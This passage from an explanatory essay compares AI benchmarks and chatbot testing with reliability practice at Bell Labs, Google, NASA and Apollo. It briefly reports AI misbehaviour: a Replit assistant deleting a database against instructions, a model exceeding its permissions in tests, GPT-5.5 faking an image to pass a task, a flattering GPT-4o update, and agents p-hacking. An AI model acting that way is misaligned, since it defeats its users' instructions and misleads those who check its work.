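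An average also counts every failure equally. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant made by Replit, a coding company, that deleted a working database despite instructions forbidding it. On most benchmarks, that would lower the agent's score only as much as a wrongly formatted date. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most failures by agents are harmless and a few are catastrophic, and recommends examining everything an agent does during a task, not only the final result. Rabanser and colleagues left the severity of failures out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does terrible damage the other 1% would still get a good average.

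### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Some benchmarks try to measure harm, but a model can improve on them without any work on safety. For example, if a truthfulness test asks about common misconceptions, a model that knows more facts will repeat fewer of those misconceptions, even if its developers did nothing to make it more honest.

*Safetywashing* (2024) looked for this pattern by comparing dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. Many safety scores rose in step with both capability and the amount of computing used in training. The paper calls it safetywashing to pass off such gains as progress on safety. It proposes that safety researchers focus on goals they can measure separately from general capability.

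A safety benchmark whose scores rise with capability still has some value, since users are safer if more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes. But it can't show that a firm's safety work succeeded, and it's unlikely to give warning of harms that grow with capability, such as help with hacking.

The later results from Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a test's value to a buyer who already has capability scores depends on what it measures. In the customer service tasks, each company's most capable models were the best at following rules, such as checking a customer's identity before changing a booking. A high score for rule-following may therefore add little information. Consistency scores add more, since consistency often did not improve with capability.

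Firms now advertise safety results too. OpenAI's launch post for *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. Astra never did, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time.

That is a large improvement, but some of it could come from greater capability. On a difficult but possible task, a stronger model may succeed by permitted means and have no reason to overstep. Only the impossible tasks test restraint alone. The number of cases also matters, since no violations in 100 cases would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. OpenAI designed the test, so the same result from an outside evaluator would be stronger evidence.

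### Tests built from paid work

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks and counts the failures, so buyers can rely less on what sellers choose to tell them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with a list of achievements, including formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These are impressive, but a list of successes doesn't show how often the models failed at similar work, or whether a rival could have done the same.

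The Remote Labor Index addresses some of the usual complaints about benchmarks by using jobs that somebody paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced the benchmark, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* explains how it works. Freelancers supplied 240 finished projects, such as animations, floor plans and data reports, together with the client's instructions and files. On average, a project took a professional about 29 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files, and three human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. All but ten of the projects are private, which makes leaks less likely.

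At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. On 240 projects, that is a rise from six successes to about 99 in just over a year.

Some of the early rise came from giving agents larger budgets and feedback on their work. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had $150 and a second agent that criticised its work so that it could make corrections. A customer can provide the same budget and feedback, so the improvement is real, but it isn't due to the model alone.

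Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, adjusted to match human decisions on earlier models. It accepted far too many projects from newer models. For GPT-5.5, it accepted 17.9% of projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D, and catching this required opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a firm compare two versions, but anyone using its percentages to plan replacing freelancers would have greatly overestimated the models.

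An AI agent whose work is accepted 41% of the time can still be worth hiring if the client can recognise bad work and throw it away, although a human freelancer with that record would soon run out of clients. If an attempt costs $150 and the client pays a professional whenever the agent fails, trying the agent first saves money on projects that would otherwise cost more than about $363, ignoring the time spent checking. This calculation doesn't suit work in which mistakes are hard to spot or do damage before anyone notices. The index also leaves out jobs that involve dealing with clients directly, such as tutoring and customer service.

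Tests at Epoch AI, a research group, suggest that a model can score highly on benchmarks and still fall short at real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the group's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking scheme. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tested the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities, and neither met the standard the group expects of an employee.

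Benchmarks barely cover many jobs. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks to American occupations and found that only 208 of 923 had a task with at least five test questions. Among healthcare practitioners, only 12 of 89 occupations did. A hospital choosing a model will mostly have to test it on the hospital's own work.

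## Setting a failure limit before building, as Bell Labs did for telephone exchanges

Bell Labs was still designing its first mass-produced electronic telephone exchange when it set a limit on how often the exchange could fail. Engineers chose parts, duplicate equipment and repair methods to stay within that limit, whereas a benchmark measures a model that already exists.

### Two hours in 40 years

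The No. 1 Electronic Switching System, or No. 1 ESS, was a telephone exchange that used a computer to connect callers' lines. The first one opened in Succasunna, New Jersey, in May 1965. In the Bell System Technical Journal (1964), the engineers Downing, Nowak and Tuomenoksa set limits of two hours out of service over the exchange's 40-year life and 0.02% of calls handled incorrectly.

Two hours in 40 years is three minutes a year, or an availability of 99.9994%. Toy gives a stricter limit on mishandled calls, 0.01%, but he cites the 1964 article, so his figure may be a slip. Bell Labs kept the two-hour limit for later machines. *No. 1 ESS ADF* (1970) applies it to an exchange for data messages, and Kuhn (1997), a computer scientist at the US standards institute, wrote that AT&T had for several decades expected its switches to meet it.

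The engineers chose limits that would make the new exchange competitive with existing electromechanical ones. Those older exchanges shared the work among several control units, so losing one unit only reduced the number of calls they could handle. The No. 1 ESS had a single processor for up to 65,000 lines, so without a spare, one bad component could have cut off a whole district.

### Sharing out the two hours

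A call passes through a chain of equipment, and a failure in any link stops the call, so the downtimes of all the links had to total no more than two hours. The engineers gave about one hour to the central control, which carries out the program's instructions, based on its share of the components. According to Toy, the whole processor, including its memories, had two-thirds of the allowance, or 80 minutes.

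Given a share of the allowed downtime, the designers of each part could work out how reliable it had to be. The central control contained about 225,000 soldered connections. The engineers optimistically estimated that each would fail once in two billion hours, so together they would produce about one failure a year. The 13,500 transistors and 45,000 diodes would add more failures. A single central control built from affordable components could not meet the limit, so Bell Labs installed two.

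Bell Labs duplicated the unit that read the sensors on subscribers' lines, because it served many subscribers. Each line had only one sensor, since a failure there cut off only the subscriber on that line.

### What a second processor buys

Suppose each of two identical processors fails f times an hour, and technicians can repair m processors an hour. Toy gives a formula for the mean time to failure (MTTF), the average time until both are out of service at once:

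MTTF = m/(2f²)

If each processor fails once per 1,000 hours, one or the other fails about every 500 hours. When a repair takes two hours, the chance that the second processor fails before the first is repaired is about 2 in 1,000. About one failure in 500 therefore becomes an outage, and the exchange goes down about once every 250,000 hours, or 28.5 years. If a repair takes 20 hours, about one failure in 50 becomes an outage, and the exchange goes down about once every 2.9 years.

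The same reasoning shows how good the central control had to be. The Bell System Technical Journal article assumes two-hour repairs and estimates that one central control would run for between 360 and 1,800 hours before failing, depending on how reliable the components turned out to be. To stay within its hour of downtime, it needed 1,200:

| Average time between failures | Downtime in 40 years with one central control | Downtime in 40 years with two |
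|---|---|---|
| 360 hours | about 1,900 hours | about 11 hours |
| 1,200 hours | about 580 hours | about 58 minutes |
| 1,800 hours | about 390 hours | about 26 minutes |

In the middle row, each central control is out of service for about one hour in 600. If the two fail independently, both are out at the same time for about one hour in 360,000, or roughly one hour in 40 years.

The calculation also assumes that technicians start a repair as soon as something breaks. If a spare could fail unnoticed and stay broken for a week, the exchange with the 28.5-year average would go down in less than a year. Bell Labs therefore had both central controls do the same work in step, and circuits compared their results every few millionths of a second.

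When the results differed, a program identified the faulty copy and switched it off, usually within a few milliseconds. If that took more than 40 milliseconds, a separate circuit began trying different combinations of processor, memory and wiring. Each combination had to run a test program laid out like a maze with only one correct route. If it left that route, a timer stopped the test and the circuit tried the next combination.

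### Breaking the exchange on purpose

Technicians could keep repairs short only if they could find the bad part quickly. At a trial exchange in Morris, Illinois, engineers introduced more than 50,000 known faults into the central control and recorded how its diagnostic program responded to each. They sorted the results into a book of some 1,200 pages. A technician could look up a diagnostic result there to find which circuit to replace.

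When engineers tested the book by introducing faults, about 60% of the faults gave a result that exactly matched an entry. They could identify another 16% using rather awkward rules, which left nearly a quarter unidentified. For the No. 1 ESS, they planned to introduce about 200,000 faults into the central control and to arrange the new book so that technicians could find near matches.

These experiments also showed whether the exchange detected each fault and recovered from it. Toy reports that engineers corrected the weaknesses they found. But they introduced only hardware faults, one at a time, so the experiments couldn't show how the exchange would handle a programming error or a technician unplugging the wrong circuit.

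### What went wrong in service

The 1964 article warned that the first design would probably miss some of its objectives. In *Early No. 1 ESS Field Experiences*, Haugk (1967) reported that the nine exchanges in use had met the objectives, judging by customers' reactions and technical measures. Toy, also at Bell Labs but with a decade more data, says that the first exchanges had many outages because of faulty software, faulty hardware and inexperienced staff.

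Toy's account is more convincing on this point. Nine exchanges were allowed a combined 27 minutes of downtime a year, so one long outage could put them over the limit, and a year without one proved little. By 1978 there were more than 1,000 exchanges, with a combined allowance of about 50 hours a year, enough to measure their performance properly. It had improved steadily as engineers corrected errors and technicians gained experience.

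Engineers had usually blamed hardware for all the downtime. Field records of outages caused by the processor gave a different picture:

| Cause | Share of downtime | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20% | Both copies of a unit break |
| Software | 15% | A program error corrupts the memory |
| Recovery | 35% | The exchange fails to isolate a faulty unit |
| Human procedure | 30% | A technician repairing the spare pulls a circuit out of the working processor |

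The formula for two processors covers only the first row. Even with perfect hardware, the exchanges would still have had 80% of this downtime. The largest share came from problems with fault recovery, which Toy calls the system's most complex and difficult function.

### Control charts and undersea repeaters

In 1924, Walter Shewhart, a physicist in the Bell System, devised a way to decide which failures to investigate. His control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits three standard deviations above and below its average. Suppose an exchange normally mishandles 20 calls out of 100,000 in its busiest hour. Chance alone gives that number a standard deviation of about 4.5, so the upper limit is about 33. Engineers would look for a cause if the exchange mishandled 40 calls, but not if it mishandled 28, because adjusting a machine in response to chance variation can make it worse.

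A control chart can't replace a failure limit, because its control limits are calculated from the process's own past performance. An exchange that mishandled 500 calls every hour would look steady on the chart.

The first transatlantic telephone cable, opened in 1956, needed a different approach from the exchanges because replacing one of its seabed amplifiers, called repeaters, meant sending a ship. The repeaters contained about 300 vacuum tubes in total, and Bell Labs aimed for 20 years of service. For a 90% chance that no tube would fail in that time, each tube's chance of failing had to be below 1 in 2,800. The designers used an old, well-tested type of tube and ran it gently. The cable stayed in service until 1978.

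### How much the monopoly explains

Regulators allowed AT&T to earn a set rate of return on its investment. A second processor added to that investment, so the company had less reason to leave it out than a competitive firm would have. Regulators later tried price caps, under which a telephone company keeps what it saves, and Kraushaar recalls widespread concern that companies would let service quality fall. That concern makes sense only if the older system had protected quality to some extent.

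But AT&T couldn't spend without limit. EBSCO's *AT&T Is Ordered to Reduce Charges* describes how an investigation by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telephone regulator, led to a $120 million cut in long-distance charges in 1967. The No. 1 ESS also had to compete on cost with older exchanges, and its designers used cheap relays wherever they were fast enough.

Toy says that cost mattered more in the design of the No. 2 ESS, a smaller exchange for suburbs, but that reliability was equally important in all the systems. Its engineers gave up a code that could correct memory errors and kept a simpler check that could only detect them. This saved money without relaxing the failure limit. A competitive firm could do the same, and a company like Meta can certainly afford a spare processor.

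### New York's overloaded exchanges

A secure income didn't prevent a telephone crisis in New York at the end of the 1960s. When the advertising agency Benton & Bowles moved into new offices in Manhattan, for five weeks its callers heard static, endless busy signals or nothing at all. Time magazine reported that the agency made 10,000 calls a day through PLaza 8, the first of the city's three computerised exchanges and one of its most overloaded. The agency ran a full-page newspaper advertisement listing 801 employees whom nobody could reach.

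New York Telephone, part of the Bell System, held down investment and maintenance in 1968 because it expected the economy to slow, but business boomed. According to the FCC, severe delays in getting a dial tone in some exchanges helped prompt an investigation of AT&T.

PLaza 8 was presumably a No. 1 ESS, and it may well have been within its downtime limit while customers were furious, because an exchange with too many callers is still running. The limit covered what the designers could control, but someone else decided how many exchanges to buy and how many lines to connect to each.

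Overload remained a problem long afterwards. Kuhn analysed large American telephone outages from April 1992 to March 1994 and multiplied the length of each outage by the number of customers it affected. By that measure, overloads caused 44% of the downtime and software errors only 2%. The overload figure is too high, since the reports counted everyone an overloaded exchange served, including people whose calls got through. The service as a whole had a much looser target than the switches. Local networks aimed for 99.93% availability, or about six hours of downtime a year, which Kuhn describes as an accepted balance between benefit and cost.

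### One bug in 114 switches

AT&T's network failed for nine hours on 15 January 1990. By then the company had given up its local telephone companies and was competing for long-distance customers. *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* (Sims, 1990) reported that only 83 million of the 148 million calls dialled that day went through. "We didn't live up to our own standards of quality," the company's chairman said.

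*All Circuits are Busy Now* (Burke, 1995), a student paper based on press reports and books, explains the chain of events. A switch in New York reset itself for four seconds, then sent out the calls that had built up. Another switch received two of its messages less than a hundredth of a second apart. Because of a faulty line in the recovery software, the second message overwrote important data. The switch detected the damage, handed over to its backup and reset itself. Another closely spaced pair of messages then knocked out the backup. When the switch recovered, it sent out its own backlog and set off the same failure elsewhere.

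All 114 switches ran the same program, which technicians had installed in December to speed up certain messages. It had passed extensive tests and survived the Christmas rush.

The formula for two processors assumes that they fail independently, but a shared bug can disable both at once. If one fault in 100 did this, the exchange that was supposed to go down once every 28.5 years would go down about once every five, and buying better spares would hardly help.

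Competition is not a clear explanation for the outages. AT&T had rivals to worry about and wanted faster software, but an outage could also lose it customers. After the 1990 failure, its rival MCI soon heard from customers who wanted to switch. The types of failure were also familiar from the monopoly years. The 1990 outage began in recovery software, and AT&T blamed another, in September 1991, on staff not following its procedures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future*.

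### Google's error budgets

Google's engineers use a failure limit to decide when a team may release new software. The people who run a service and those who develop it agree on an availability target, such as 99.9% over 30 days. The remaining 0.1%, about 43 minutes, is the error budget, the amount of failure the service may have before new releases stop.

Suppose the drawing app adopts this rule. Early in the month, a bad release takes it offline for 25 minutes. A week later, another release makes 10% of requests fail for two hours, which counts as 12 minutes offline. The team has six minutes left, and a third mistake uses them up. The team can then release only urgent repairs until the first outage is more than 30 days old.

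The rule settles in advance the argument between developers, who want to release new features, and the people on call at night, who want nothing to change. Without a budget, whoever has more influence that week tends to win. The rule also discourages excessive caution. Under Google's approach, a team that never uses its budget could release faster, because users whose phones often lose their connection won't notice a slightly more dependable server.

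Over 40 years, a target of 99.9% would allow about 350 hours of downtime, or 175 times Bell Labs' limit, which is reasonable for a drawing app. More importantly, Bell Labs' limit shaped the design of the exchange before it was built, while an error budget mostly controls how fast a team changes a service that already exists.

An error budget can protect users only from the failures it counts, and a video that keeps a child awake counts as a success.

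### Leveson's argument

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, calls high reliability "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that safety is a property of the whole system, so checking each part separately cannot establish it. She recommends treating safety as a control problem, in which designers work out what the system must never do and then make sure that something prevents it.

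This leads to different remedies from the duplicate equipment Bell Labs used. Dulac and colleagues, who include Leveson, rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Extra equipment can even cause an accident. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues prefer to remove a hazard or make a mistake impossible, for instance by using connectors that fit only the right socket. They also recommend lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting every way a ship might sink.

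Some reliability engineers think Leveson goes too far. In *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, an engineer with over 30 years' experience accepts her point but still believes that reliability and safety are correlated.

How strongly reliability and safety are correlated depends on the product. The main danger from a telephone exchange is that someone can't call an ambulance, so making it more reliable also makes it safer. In a chemical plant, a valve that sticks may kill somebody. Making the imaginary feed more reliable would make it less safe, since a second copy of the server would keep the videos from ever stopping.

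Leveson's argument doesn't rule out a numerical limit, but it means the firm has to choose the right thing to count. Dulac and colleagues point out that employees can be extremely reliable at meeting a goal that has nothing to do with safety. A team that never misses its target for the time users spend on a product is one example.

### A failure limit for a feed or chatbot

For a feed, the limit might be that no more than one in 1,000 users under 16 is still watching after midnight on a school night. The firm already records when people watch, although some children lie about their age. It could take the number from an older product, as Bell Labs did, for example by requiring that the recommended feed keep no more children awake than a chronological one. An A/B test could check this within weeks.

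The firm could also follow Leveson and stop the feed at 11 p.m. for these accounts. Meta's settlement with the states includes time limits for users under 18. A time limit is easier to check than a statistical limit, but it doesn't stop the feed from showing harmful videos earlier in the day.

A chatbot needs stricter limits for more serious failures. Bell Labs allowed its exchange to mishandle 0.02% of calls. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users each had one conversation a week, the same rate would allow 160,000 bad conversations a week. Few people would mind if those conversations recommended too much salt in a soup, but the limit would be far too loose if they encouraged users' delusions. A firm might accept one bad recipe in 1,000, but allow the chatbot to endorse a delusion in only one of every 10,000 replies to users who express one.

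To test the stricter limit, the firm could copy the experiments at Morris and run the chatbot through simulated conversations with deluded users. It would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000. It would also need to establish that simulated users behave like real ones, which is harder than establishing that a diode broken on purpose behaves like one that fails in use.

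The firm might add a second model to check replies before users see them. If the chatbot endorses one delusion in 100 and the checker misses one bad reply in 100, users should see only one delusion in 10,000 endorsed. But if both models were trained on similar data, they may fail on the same conversations, much as AT&T's backup processors failed on the same messages. In the worst case, the checker would miss every bad reply and the rate would still be one in 100.

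Measuring the rate in real use is harder still, because it is less clear when a chatbot's sympathy becomes encouragement of a delusion than when a telephone call reaches the wrong number. Suppose a chatbot just meets the limit, so that 100,000 conversations with deluded users contain ten real failures. If reviewers find all ten but also wrongly flag one good conversation in 1,000, they will report about 110 failures, and the chatbot's failure rate will appear to be 11 times the limit. The firm could ask psychiatrists to check the flagged conversations and remove the false reports, but that wouldn't uncover any failures the reviewers had missed.

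## Testing before release, in A/B tests and in Space Shuttle software

A firm that has set a limit on how often its chatbot may endorse a delusion has to check whether a new version stays within it. Consumer technology firms mostly test changes with A/B tests, in which only some users get the new version. The engineers who wrote the Space Shuttle's software couldn't test a new version on a small share of users, so they spent months looking for errors on paper and in simulators before each flight.

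### The steps of an A/B test

Suppose the drawing app's team is testing its evening reminder. It first chooses a main metric, next-day retention, which is normally 50%, and decides that the smallest rise worth having is half a percentage point. That decision determines how many users it needs. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, a common formula is:

users in each group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

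Here p is the share of users who come back without the reminder, and q is the share who come back with it. For 50% and 50.5%, the formula gives about 157,000 users in each group. The team decides to use 200,000 in each group and run the test for two full weeks, since people draw more at weekends.

Next the team needs guardrail metrics, which the reminder must not worsen however much it improves retention. The team is worried about sleep, which it can't measure, so it uses the share of users who open the app after midnight. That share is normally 10%, and the team will accept a rise of up to 0.25 percentage points, or 2,500 of the app's million daily users.

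Suppose late-night use rises by 0.12 points in the test. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size, so the rise is not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a rise of 0.28 points. At Spotify, a music-streaming company, a change passes a guardrail only if the data rule out a deterioration larger than the agreed margin (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024, *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*). Under that rule the reminder fails, and the team has to run a larger test or change the reminder.

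Schultzberg and colleagues show that adding guardrails doesn't make a harmful change more likely to pass, because a change must pass all of them, but it does make a harmless change less likely to pass. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent guardrails, it has only a 33% chance of passing all five. Raising that chance back to 80% would take about 80% more users, so a team in a hurry has a reason to keep its list of guardrails short.

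Spotify also checks whether the test worked. If the drawing app's team assigned users to two equal groups but received data from 200,000 people in one and 197,000 in the other, a gap that large would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The new version might have crashed on some phones before they could send any data, so the results would leave out the users with the worst experience.

Before seeing any data, the team should also write down which results will lead to a launch. If it searched 20 unrelated metrics afterwards for an improvement, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one by luck. Statisticians call this p-hacking. Some companies now have AI agents analyse their experiments. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) warns that an agent's "eagerness to help" can lead to p-hacking unless the company has fixed its launch criteria in advance.

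### What companies choose to guard

Schultzberg and colleagues give the example of a team that tries to increase the minutes people spend on music. The team uses minutes spent on podcasts as a guardrail and also watches for a rise in the share of users who experience a crash. These checks are sensible, but the guardrail protects one kind of engagement from another, and neither check would detect that people were losing sleep.

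*A/B Agent* (2026) describes an AI system that repeatedly adjusts an online sales strategy and tests it on real customers. Its first attempt raised the value of goods sold by 1.1% but worsened the guardrail metrics by an average of 0.4%. By the fifth attempt, sales were up 4.8% and all four guardrails had improved. So a company that keeps looking for a better version may not have to give up growth to protect its guardrails. But the results cover only commercial measures (sales, orders, clicks and watch time), so they show only that one of these didn't improve at the expense of the others.

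Failing a guardrail doesn't always stop a launch. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent judges experiments on recommendations. The system blocks a change that makes a guardrail metric much worse, but if the metric gets only moderately worse, the change goes to a review and can still launch if the gain is large enough. Without such a review, one badly chosen threshold could block a useful change. The risk is that reviewers weigh a precise figure for the gain against a vague concern about the harm.

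Small losses can also add up. If the drawing app launched ten changes in a year and each used up its full margin, another 25,000 people would be awake after midnight, even though every change had passed its test. *Neutral Is Not Free* (2026) proposes that a central board decide how much expected loss a company will accept in exchange for faster launches. The board would also standardise the calculation, so teams couldn't make a risky change look safe by using optimistic assumptions.

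### Harms too rare for the test

Suppose a firm tests a new chatbot on 100,000 people and finds that it harmed none of them. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance that none of n people is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians treat 3/n as the highest plausible rate, a method called the rule of three. For 100,000 people, that rate is 30 per million, which would be 24,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

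| Test users, none of them harmed | Highest plausible rate | People harmed among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 per million | 240,000 |
| 100,000 | 30 per million | 24,000 |
| 3 million | 1 per million | 800 |
| 24 million | 0.125 per million | 100 |

The true rate may be far lower, even zero. But to rule out more than 100 victims, the firm would have to test the chatbot on 24 million people, and most companies would consider a test that large to be a launch.

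Harms that already occur without the new version are harder to test for, because the firm has to detect an increase. Suppose a new version raised the share of users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week from 0.07%, OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, to 0.08%, or 80,000 more people. The test would need about 1.2 million users in each group to detect this increase, according to the formula used for the evening reminder. With 100,000 in each, the firm would expect 70 cases in one group and 80 in the other, and it would recognise the difference as real only about one time in eight.

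A test with 1.2 million users in each group is large enough only if the firm records every case. A server logs each visit automatically, but the firm has to recognise a breakdown from what a person types. If its software finds half of the cases, the test needs about 2.4 million users in each group. A test of any size will miss a harm that nobody has thought to look for.

### Slow harms, novelty and people outside the test

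A two-week test can also mislead a firm because people may open a new feature out of curiosity and then forget about it. The relationship-seeking chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial lost most of their early lead in engagement within a month. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update looked good in an A/B test shortly before the company had to withdraw it.

An A/B test compares two groups on the assumption that what happens to one doesn't affect the other. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) considers a ride-hailing company that pays drivers extra to serve certain zones. Suppose two zones have 100 rides a day each, and a bonus in the first draws drivers away from the second, so that the first rises to 110 rides and the second falls to 90. The test shows a gain of 20 rides, although the total hasn't changed and people in the second zone wait longer.

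The paper's remedy is to estimate how far such spillovers could distort the results and subtract that amount before deciding whether a plan is safe. If no plan passes, the company leaves things as they are. This works for drivers and passengers because the company has data on both. It wouldn't help the sister of a man whose chatbot told him he had nothing to apologise for. She may never have used the chatbot, in which case she isn't in either group.

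### How the Shuttle's software group looked for errors

The Shuttle's main flight program controlled its engines, steering and landing. It had about 420,000 lines of code, and IBM and later Lockheed Martin maintained it for NASA. Fishman (1996), in *They Write the Right Stuff*, reported that the last three versions had one error each and that the last 11 versions had 17 errors in total. He wrote that a commercial program of similar complexity would have 5,000 errors.

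The Shuttle software group did about a third of its work before anyone wrote any code. NASA and the programmers first agreed in writing on exactly what the program should do in each circumstance. One change, which let the Shuttle navigate by satellite, affected 6,366 lines of code and had 2,500 pages of specifications. The specifications for the whole program ran to 40,000 pages.

The programmers then handed the code to verifiers, who reported to a different boss and whose job was to find as many flaws as they could. The programmers hated to let the verifiers find anything, so they began holding their own formal inspections. By the time of Fishman's article, the group was finding 85% of its errors before formal testing began and 99.9% before NASA received the program.

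For every error in almost 20 years, the group recorded who had found it, what they were doing at the time, and why each earlier check had missed it. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), a report from a body that advises the US government on science, lists four steps that followed:

1. Remove the fault.
2. Identify its root cause.
3. Correct the weakness in the process that let it through.
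4. Search the rest of the program for similar faults.

Fishman describes a rounding error that stopped the Shuttle's robot arm during crew training. It wasn't dangerous, but the group searched for the same weakness in other code and found it in eight places. Seven were harmless, but the eighth controlled the main antenna and could have cut off contact with the ground at a critical moment.

The Shuttle software group took so much care over its process because testing alone could not practically show that failures were rare enough. Engineers wanted critical software to fail less than once in ten million hours of operation, or even less than once in a billion. By the rule of three, demonstrating the first figure would take 30 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 3,400 years. The group instead used its records to predict how many errors a new version should contain. If programmers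 and verifiers found fewer, they kept looking.

According to Fishman, this work took 260 people and $35 million a year, or about $83 for each line of the program. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) puts the full cost of developing and checking the software at about $100 million a year. Testing was also slow. SLDinfo's *Two Aerospace Eras Cross* reports that a change typically spent nine months in the company's simulators and another six in a NASA laboratory.

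### Errors that flew anyway

Fishman called the software "bug-free", which was an exaggeration even by his own figures. An error count includes only the errors that people have found. Orr, who had worked on verifying the software, says in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015) that it still contained more than 300 undiscovered errors when Challenger was lost in 1986 (software did not cause that accident). The group found these errors over the next 25 years.

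Some of the software errors that flew on the Shuttle could have killed a crew. In September 1981, a fuel spill delayed the second flight, and its astronauts returned to Houston for more practice. During a simulated emergency landing in Spain, all four main computers froze at the same time. They ran the same program and so had the same fault, as AT&T's 114 switches did nine years later. A fifth computer with different software took over after ten seconds. The fault had been aboard the first flight, but it would have appeared only if the last two engines had failed within about a second and a half of each other.

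The National Research Council's 1993 committee counted 16 errors in versions of the Shuttle's software released since 1981 that could have destroyed the Shuttle or killed its crew. Eight were in code that flew, although no crew encountered them. The committee found that inspectors gave too little attention to rare combinations of events, such as an equipment failure during an emergency. An earlier study for NASA estimated that handling rare conditions better could prevent more than half of all software failures found in late testing, and over two-thirds of the most serious.

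It also found that inspectors mostly checked whether the code matched its requirements, without asking whether the requirements were right. In May 1992 the crew of Endeavour was trying to reach a stranded Intelsat satellite when the program that calculated their engine firings failed to produce an answer, because it was comparing numbers stored with different precision. Controllers on the ground had to find a workaround. The requirements had specified the mismatched precision, so IBM's senior manager was right to say that the code had been "properly coded" and had passed its tests.

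An independent contractor that NASA paid to check the software had found over 3,400 places where the program mixed precisions. To save money, NASA's Shuttle managers had limited the detailed analysis to functions they considered critical to safety, which did not include this function. They had also planned to drop the contractor, which would have saved $3.2 million a year. The committee concluded that the process would be inadequate without this independent check, and NASA kept it.

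By the end of the programme, NASA estimated that a software error would cause a disaster in about one ascent in 4,400, according to Orr. NASA ranked this as the sixth-highest risk to the Shuttle, but it made up only about 2% of the total risk, which was about one in 90 per flight.

### Apollo's rule about test failures

The engineers who built Apollo's lunar module, the craft that landed astronauts on the Moon, faced a similar problem with hardware. They couldn't test-fly a module before its mission, and its ascent engine had no backup. One of President Kennedy's advisers had calculated from existing failure rates that one successful landing would take 40 attempts.

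Gavin (2003), in *Oral History Transcript*, recalls that his team at Grumman, the module's manufacturer, responded by deciding that "there should be no such thing as a random failure". They believed that every test failure had a cause, which a patient engineer could find and correct. The team set out to reduce, one cause at a time, the failure rates that the adviser had treated as fixed in his calculation.

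Erickson reports in *Lessons from the Lunar Module Program* (2020) that ground tests over a decade produced 14,247 failures or anomalies. Engineers explained all but 22, and for those they replaced the parts involved. All six of the module's Moon landings succeeded.

NASA applied much the same rule to the rest of the spacecraft. Simpkinson's *Testing to Ensure Mission Success* says engineers must document, explain and correct every suspected failure in production equipment, "no matter how insignificant or unrelated" it seems. His reason is that big failures always get attention, but small unreported ones turn up later in flight.

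NASA learned to test more thoroughly partly from its own neglect. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts on the launch pad in 1967, it surveyed its suppliers and found that many of their tests for faulty workmanship were inadequate or didn't exist. It then introduced tougher vibration and temperature tests, which Simpkinson estimates caught about 65 potentially critical hardware failures per flight. Spacecraft on the first six crewed missions still had about eight hardware failures each, but none endangered the crew or the mission.

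Engineers also investigated oddities that had done no damage. According to NASA's *What Made Apollo A Success?* (1970), the temperature of a fuel cell on Apollo 10 began to swing up and down. The swings were harmless, but nobody could be sure they would remain harmless without knowing the cause. In the few weeks before Apollo 11, engineers found the cause, showed that the swings couldn't grow, and devised a procedure to stop them.

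Apollo engineers did not correct every anomaly. Arabian's *Action on Mission Evaluation and Flight Anomalies* describes a segment of an Apollo 11 display that failed to light up. Engineers found several possible causes but no record of any of them happening before. They called it a "random failure" and took no corrective action because the crew had other ways to get the information.

Shewhart advised against reacting to chance variation because he worried that people would adjust a machine without knowing what was wrong with it. Apollo's rule is consistent with that advice, because Apollo's engineers generally looked for the cause before they changed anything.

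In an A/B test, by contrast, analysts compare totals and may never look at individual failures. Suppose that among 100,000 people using a new chatbot, three receive advice to stop taking their medication, compared with one in the control group. The difference isn't statistically significant, so the change passes. Under Apollo's rule, somebody would read all four conversations, find out why the chatbot gave that advice, and search for similar cases. This would be harder than tracing a fault in a circuit, because nobody can point to the line of code that produced the reply. A firm whose chatbot has 800 million users could still investigate every answer that might have killed somebody, though it couldn't investigate every poor one.

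### Forecasting failures nobody has seen yet

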